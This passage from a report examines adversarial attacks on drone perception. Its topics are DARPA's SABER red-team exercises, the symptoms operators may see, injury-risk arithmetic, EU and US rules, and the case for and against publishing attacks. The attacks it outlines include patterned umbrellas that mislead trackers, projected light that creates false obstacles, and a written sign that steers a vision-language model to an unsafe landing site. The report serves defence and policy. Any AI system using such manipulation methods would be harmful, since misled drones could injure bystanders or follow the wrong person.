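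*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), written by the programme's manager, describes a plan for two nine-month exercises of four experiments each, the first with a ground vehicle and the second with a helicopter-like drone. The red team can combine physical objects, altered data, hacking and radio interference, and can target anything from the training data to the scene in front of the camera. In the drone exercise, it tries to make reconnaissance or strike missions fail. One possible attack cuts off or hijacks human control, then manipulates the drone's sensor data. Because a pilot could not take over, the exercise could show how the drone copes without one of its main fallbacks.

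Bastian's plan measures the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1/(θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C),

where T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to make them comparable, and the three weights θ add up to 1. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. The plan lists the mission failure rate as the measure under attack in the drone exercise, but the formula only makes sense with the success rate. Otherwise, an attack that caused more failures would get a lower score.

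Suppose a drone completes 90% of its missions normally and 45% under attack, so P is 0.5. If T and C are both 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, R is 1/0.45 ≈ 2.2. If the team then produces the same attack in half the time, R rises by 12.5% to 2.5. That would exceed the second experiment's goal of a 10% improvement, although the drone failed no more often. Readers would therefore need the mission success rates as well as R to judge the danger to a drone.

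DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the red team's effectiveness will depend partly on how much it worsens the decisions of a person supervising the system. The programme's exercises will compare attackers with different levels of access and examine how easily the defenders can detect an attack. They exclude large generative models, so they won't show whether a written sign can mislead a drone guided by a vision-language model. The programme also doesn't cover improving the defenders' systems, although the red team will give the defenders feedback.

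BAE Systems received a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract that includes field tests. The plan Bastian described in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* begins with four months of preparation, followed by the ground vehicle exercise. If the schedule started with the BAE contract, the drone exercise would begin around March 2027.

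No exercise results appear to be public as of early December 2026. Exercise participants need a SECRET-level security clearance, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. Civilian drone operators may therefore learn little from the programme, even if it finds serious weaknesses.

### What an operator would have to learn

An exercise on false images could begin with the symptoms an operator might see. Most of them also have ordinary causes.

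| What the operator notices | Possible attack | Ordinary cause | What could help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone stops with nothing in its path | Light that creates a false obstacle | Low sun or a repeating pattern such as a fence | The unprocessed image; a radar or laser measurement |
| A following drone approaches someone who is standing still | A pattern that shrinks the tracker's box | The tracker has fixed on part of the person or on an ordinary object | The position of the box on the screen |
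| The view swings and the box moves to another person | Sound that disturbs the camera mount | Wind or a faulty mount | The aircraft's own gyroscope, which can rule out wind but not a faulty mount |
| The drone drifts but reports a steady hover | A moving pattern on the ground | Moving water, leaves or shadows | A view of the ground below; satellite positioning confirms the drift but not its cause |
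| A visible car has no box around it | A printed pattern | An ordinary detection error | A view from another height or angle |

The operator often can't be sure what is causing a problem during the flight, so the exercise should teach them to make the drone safe before they diagnose the problem. The diagnosis matters later, when someone has to decide whether to repair the drone, avoid the area or warn other operators.

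Trainees also need practice with faults and uneventful flights, so that they can't get full marks by always reporting an attack. Suppose a trainee recognises 90% of attacks and mistakes 5% of faults for attacks. In an exercise with ten attacks and ten faults, about 95% of their attack reports would be right. If real flights had one attack for every 100 faults, only about 15% of those reports would be right. Exercises have to include a higher proportion of attacks than real flights to give trainees enough practice, but instructors should explain in the review how this affects the reliability of attack reports.

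In the tests with projected light, obstacle avoidance overrode the pilot's stick input, so to take over, a pilot has to know which flight modes still use the sensor under attack and how to leave them. Switching off obstacle avoidance removes protection against real obstacles, so trainees should practise this in a simulator first. Exercises should include a case in which the attacker has altered the video stream, because the pilot then has to rely on a direct view of the drone or on an observer.

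After landing, the operator should save the logs before another flight overwrites them. The autopilot's log alone may not be enough, because a misled drone can still fly steadily. Investigators also need the original images, the bounding boxes or distances computed from them, and the readings from other sensors, all with matching timestamps. A screen recording is less useful because video compression can remove the detail that misled the model.

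Such exercises could build on existing pilot training. *Simulation-Based Drone Failsafes Training Launched* (Wylie, 2024) reports that SIMNET Academy launched online simulator courses on complex drone failures, developed with the ArduPilot project. An instructor could add false images to similar lessons and have trainees respond before they learn whether the cause was an attack or a fault.

### Measuring whether training works

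ACTING, GARD and SABER provide no measured evidence that training helps operators deal with false images. Christou and colleagues leave a systematic evaluation of ACTING to future work. GARD's published scores measure models, and SABER's main metric measures the red team. A trainee's score in a single exercise can't show that the training helped either, because the trainee might have done just as well without it.

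A convincing study would randomly assign operators to a course on false images or to ordinary failure training. Both groups would then fly the same simulated missions, some with attacks that neither group had practised, some with ordinary faults and some with nothing wrong. The researchers would record how quickly operators made the drone safe, how often it crashed and how often operators interrupted a normal flight. A repeat test several months later would show whether the skill lasted.

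Such a study needs many operators. If training raised the share who responded safely to an attack from 50% to 70%, researchers would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. NIST has run an event at which 120 drone pilots could try its standard flying tests, which give each pilot a numerical score. Even 120 pilots would be too few if each faced only one attack. Testing each pilot on several different attacks would provide more data, but one pilot's results are not independent of each other, and pilots might improve during the test.

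## What a misled camera means for flight safety, and what the rules require

Whether a false image harms anyone depends on what the drone is doing and who is nearby. The image first has to produce a false estimate, and the estimate a wrong command. The aircraft then has to move dangerously, and someone has to be in its way. The chance of injury from one attempted attack is therefore

P(injury) = P(false estimate) × P(wrong command) × P(dangerous movement) × P(injury from that movement),

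where each probability after the first assumes that the previous step has happened. If the first three are 50% and the last is 5%, about 0.6% of attempts injure someone. Halving any of the four halves the result, so a developer who can't prevent false estimates can still make the drone safer at a later step.

### Delivery over people

A delivery drone is most exposed when it descends to the customer, because the projected-light attack worked only within about 15 metres. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes the agency's proposed rules for flights beyond the operator's sight. Drones would fly from access-controlled sites, which would keep strangers away from the base but not from a customer's garden.

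A false obstacle can make the drone stop or swerve. Stopping does little harm until the battery runs low, but a swerve could take the drone into a real wall. A second distance sensor could keep the drone from acting on the camera's false estimate, and a fixed flight corridor could limit the swerve. An attack that hides a real obstacle or person is more dangerous because the drone continues on its course and its commands look normal. The operator can reduce this risk by choosing a fenced delivery point, or by lowering the package on a line while the drone stays well above head height.

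If the drone falls anyway, a parachute can reduce the harm. Ignoring air resistance, a 5-kilogram drone that falls 30 metres hits the ground with 5 × 9.8 × 30 ≈ 1,470 joules of energy. If a parachute slows it to 5 metres per second, the energy is ½ × 5 × 5² ≈ 63 joules, about 4% as much. The parachute works whatever caused the fall, but it needs time to open, so it can't help if the drone is only a few metres up. It also can't help if a misled drone flies steadily into someone.

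Legal limits on where drones may fly don't physically stop a misled drone. Rout and Kumar (2025) note in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* that authorities sometimes restrict flights at short notice, for example over a large crowd, but have few ways to enforce the restrictions if an attacker has compromised the drone.

### Following a person

When a patterned umbrella shrinks the tracker's box, the drone flies towards the person holding the umbrella. An independent distance sensor with an approach limit could stop the drone before it comes within reach. Without that safeguard, the harm depends largely on the drone's weight. The DJI Mini 4 Pro weighs just under 250 grams, so at the 5.6 metres per second recorded during one attack it had about 4 joules of energy. Its propellers could still cut someone. A 10-kilogram drone at the same speed would have about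 157 joules.

The attacker may only want to capture the drone or end its mission. UC Irvine (2026), where researchers developed the umbrella attack, says border, security and law enforcement agencies increasingly use automatic tracking. It warns that criminals could use the attack to escape police drones.

An attack that moves the tracking box to another person makes the drone follow them instead of the target. Even if the drone keeps a safe distance, police officers may then stop someone who has done nothing wrong. A limit on how close the drone may fly to people wouldn't prevent this. The officers would have to compare the person on the screen with the original target before they act.

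### Emergency landing

An emergency landing starts after something else has gone wrong, so the drone may have little battery left and no radio link. If a written sign makes a vision-language model choose a crowded roof, the drone could injure the people on it.

A separate person detector could reject a landing site that the model has approved. The software should let the detector reject sites but never approve them, to limit the damage if an attacker misleads the detector too. A downward distance sensor could stop the descent above a raised object, and a pilot could intervene if the link still works.

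The drone uses battery power on every landing site it inspects and rejects. If it has 90 seconds of flight left and needs 20 seconds to reach and inspect each site, it can inspect only four. An attacker who makes the drone reject safe sites could therefore leave it with no good choice. Operators can prepare by marking a few sites before the flight and keeping people away from them.

### Why accident rates don't apply to an attacker

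Engineers often estimate risk from how frequently parts fail. Suppose a camera system gives a dangerously false distance for one second in every ten hours (36,000 seconds), at random times, and the drone spends 10 seconds of each flight above a busy street. The chance of a false distance over the street is then about 10 in 36,000, or 1 in 3,600, per flight. An attacker, however, can wait beside the street. If the attack works half the time, the chance on an attacked flight is 1 in 2, 1,800 times as high.

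Backup systems can also look safer than they are. If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 flights and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million flights. But an attacker may be able to mislead both with a single object, in which case the probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Similarly, an emergency and a misleading sign would rarely coincide by chance, but someone who jams the drone's radio link near the sign could make them coincide.

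A good safety record doesn't show that a fleet can withstand an attack either. The fleet could fly a million hours without an accident because nobody tried to mislead its cameras. If someone then published a pattern that worked on its tracker, every drone with the same software could become vulnerable on the same day, whereas motors wear out at different times.

The risk to people on the ground depends partly on how often drones are attacked. Under Europe's specific operations risk assessment (SORA), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. If one attack in 1,000 killed such a person, one attack per 1,000 flight hours would be enough to reach that limit.

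Tests can measure the chance that an attempted attack on a drone causes harm, but not how often people will attack. Averaging that chance over random conditions would understate the risk, because an attacker can choose the light, the angle and the moment. Tests therefore need to include the worst conditions an attacker could realistically arrange.

### What has happened outside research

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented civil accident or crime in which someone deliberately misled a drone's camera. Other attacks are better documented. Sharifi and colleagues refer to incidents of false satellite signals, radio jamming and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system so that it stops responding.

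Attackers may prefer these methods, or a net. An attack on a camera could also be mistaken for pilot error or a software fault, especially if nobody saved the images, and the owner of a cheap drone has little reason to pay for an investigation. The lack of known cases therefore suggests that such attacks are uncommon, but doesn't prove that they never happen.

Armies have long used dummy vehicles and camouflage to mislead human observers, so a battlefield decoy isn't necessarily an attack on machine vision. In the best-known recent case, satellite images from 2023 showed Russian bombers with car tyres on their wings. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on an aircraft's wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise the aircraft.

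Her explanation is plausible, because even random patterns on a car's roof lowered an aerial detector's score in digital tests. Other observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the bombers from small explosive drones. There is no public evidence that the tyres made a weapon miss.

### The rules in December 2026

Two of the four sets of rules in the table are still proposals, and only the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions adversarial examples.

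| Rules | Do they cover deceptive scenes? | Do they apply to small drones? | Does simulated evidence count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORA (EU) | No, security is outside its scope | Yes, but not to most ordinary consumer flights | Yes, for some procedures |
| EASA's proposed AI specifications | Partly, through robustness and cyber threats | Undecided | Undecided |
| Part 108 (US, proposed) | Probably not, unless the attacker also interferes with the electronics | Yes, for flights beyond the operator's sight | Depends on industry standards |
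| AI Act, Article 15 (EU) | Yes, where the article applies | Only indirectly, through aviation law | No set method |

Operators use **SORA** to apply for permission for flights in the EU's "specific" category, which are riskier than ordinary consumer flights. It covers drones of any size and rates each operation from I to VI, based on factors such as the drone's size and speed, the number of people below and other air traffic. Higher ratings require stronger evidence of safety. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* adopted version 2.5 in September 2025 and kept version 2.0 in force.

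SORA explicitly excludes security, although national authorities may consider cybersecurity separately. An operator could therefore meet all of SORA's requirements without testing any adversarial patches. Some of SORA's safety measures, including parachutes and a buffer zone on the ground around the flight area, would still help during an attack.

The word "robustness" has different meanings in machine learning and in SORA. In machine learning, it usually means that a model still works when its input changes. In SORA, a safety measure's robustness is the lower of two ratings, one for how well it reduces risk and one for how strong the evidence for it is. A measure with a medium effect and weak evidence therefore has low robustness.

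Outside checks of a drone's design also depend on the risk rating. At levels I to III, EASA allows national authorities to accept the designer's own statement that the design meets the requirements. Level IV requires an EASA report on the design, and levels V and VI require a type certificate, the formal approval used for larger aircraft. Many lower-risk drones can therefore fly without an independent check of their perception software. Most consumer flights fall in the "open" category, which doesn't require a SORA.

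SORA version 2.0 accepts simulation as evidence that emergency procedures work, provided the operator shows that the simulation is valid for this purpose. To test a procedure against false images, the operator would have to show that the simulated camera and light are close enough to the real ones. But SORA excludes security, so it does not require operators to run such a test.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, which would include most object detectors. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning and generative AI later, so the first proposal does not cover some learned flight policies and vision-language models.

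The proposal also covers only systems that assist people or work with them. EASA (2026) describes a further level, where AI operates with little or no human intervention. A drone that chooses its own landing site after losing its radio link might be at that level.

In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA recommends robustness testing and evidence from normal, abnormal and unusual conditions. It also suggests asking developers how they will detect cyber threats and misuse once a system is in service. These recommendations could cover a deceptive scene, but the paper doesn't mention one or specify how much simulated evidence is enough. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, which should help clarify what the framework requires for small drones.

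US operators currently need a waiver or exemption to fly a drone beyond their sight, and must show how the drone will avoid other aircraft, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace these individual permissions with general rules for drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms). The FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, which was still under White House review on 3 December, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

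*Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025), an analysis of the proposal by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that manufacturers would have to protect drones from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions". The term includes malware but excludes physical attacks and jamming. It would therefore cover malware that alters the video stream, but probably not a printed umbrella, even if both caused the same false estimate.

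Operators would have to report a cybersecurity incident that causes loss of control within 96 hours of the event, so an operator who found altered images in a review a week later would already have missed the deadline. An umbrella attack might not count as a cybersecurity incident, but the FAA would also require reports of any loss of control and of damage above $500. The flight records listed in the FAA's fact sheet include the route and the people responsible for the flight, but not camera images, so investigators could lack the evidence to recognise an attack.

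Manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards, and those standards would determine whether tests in simulation count. Flights over people would fall into five categories, with stricter limits as population density rises. Flights over large open-air gatherings would remain banned.

Part 108 would also affect how much drones need cameras to avoid other aircraft. Drones would give way to aircraft that broadcast their position, which drones can detect by radio. Under the proposal Ryan describes, aircraft that don't broadcast would often have to give way to the drone. That rule wouldn't apply near airports or over the most densely populated areas, where a drone might still need a camera or radar to find these aircraft and a false image could be especially dangerous.

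Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand errors and faults as far as possible, and separately requires protection against people who exploit their weaknesses. iTeh Standards' page on *prEN 18282*, a draft European cybersecurity standard, gives examples of measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake". An adversarial patch fits this description, even though the attacker never touches the software.

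Article 15 doesn't apply directly to drones covered by EU aviation law. Article 108 of the Act requires the European Commission to take Article 15's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI used as a safety component. EASA presents its proposed specifications as a response to those requirements, so protection against adversarial examples may reach aviation this way. A small drone could still fall outside these requirements if its AI doesn't count as a high-risk safety component. The draft standard gives criteria for judging whether a protective measure works well enough, but Article 15 doesn't specify how many tests a developer needs or whether they may be simulated.

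### Publishing an attack

UC Irvine says the researchers reported the umbrella attack to DJI and HoverAir. Its announcement includes no reply from either company and mentions no fix. Neither company appears to have responded publicly.

Publication can help even if the manufacturer doesn't act. Police forces and other buyers usually can't inspect a commercial tracker, so without published tests they might not know to ask for an independent distance sensor. Xie, who led the study, argues that agencies should reconsider using these drones in public or for security if attackers can take control so easily. Other researchers need details of an attack to test defences against it.

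But someone can copy a printed pattern without understanding how it works. A manufacturer warned in advance has time to improve its next model, but may be unable to protect drones it has already sold. For example, a software update can't add the obstacle-avoidance sensors that the original HoverAir X1 lacks.

How much publication helps attackers depends partly on whether an ordinary printed photograph would also mislead the commercial drones. If it would, keeping the computed pattern secret would achieve little. If the computed pattern is necessary, an attacker without the file would have to repeat much of the research. Researchers could then publish the principle, the success rates and possible defences, and share the pattern only with manufacturers and other research teams, although outsiders would find the results harder to check.

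The attack may also have a legitimate use. UC Irvine says criminals already use tracking drones for stalking, and that people being stalked could use the umbrella to bring one down. Capturing the drone might also help identify its owner. But the umbrella first draws the drone's camera and propellers closer, and the falling drone could hit a bystander. Bringing it down could also create legal trouble, because US federal law makes it a crime to damage an aircraft and the FAA treats drones as aircraft. A pattern that makes the tracker lose the person it is following would be safer for them, although the stalker could select them as the target again.
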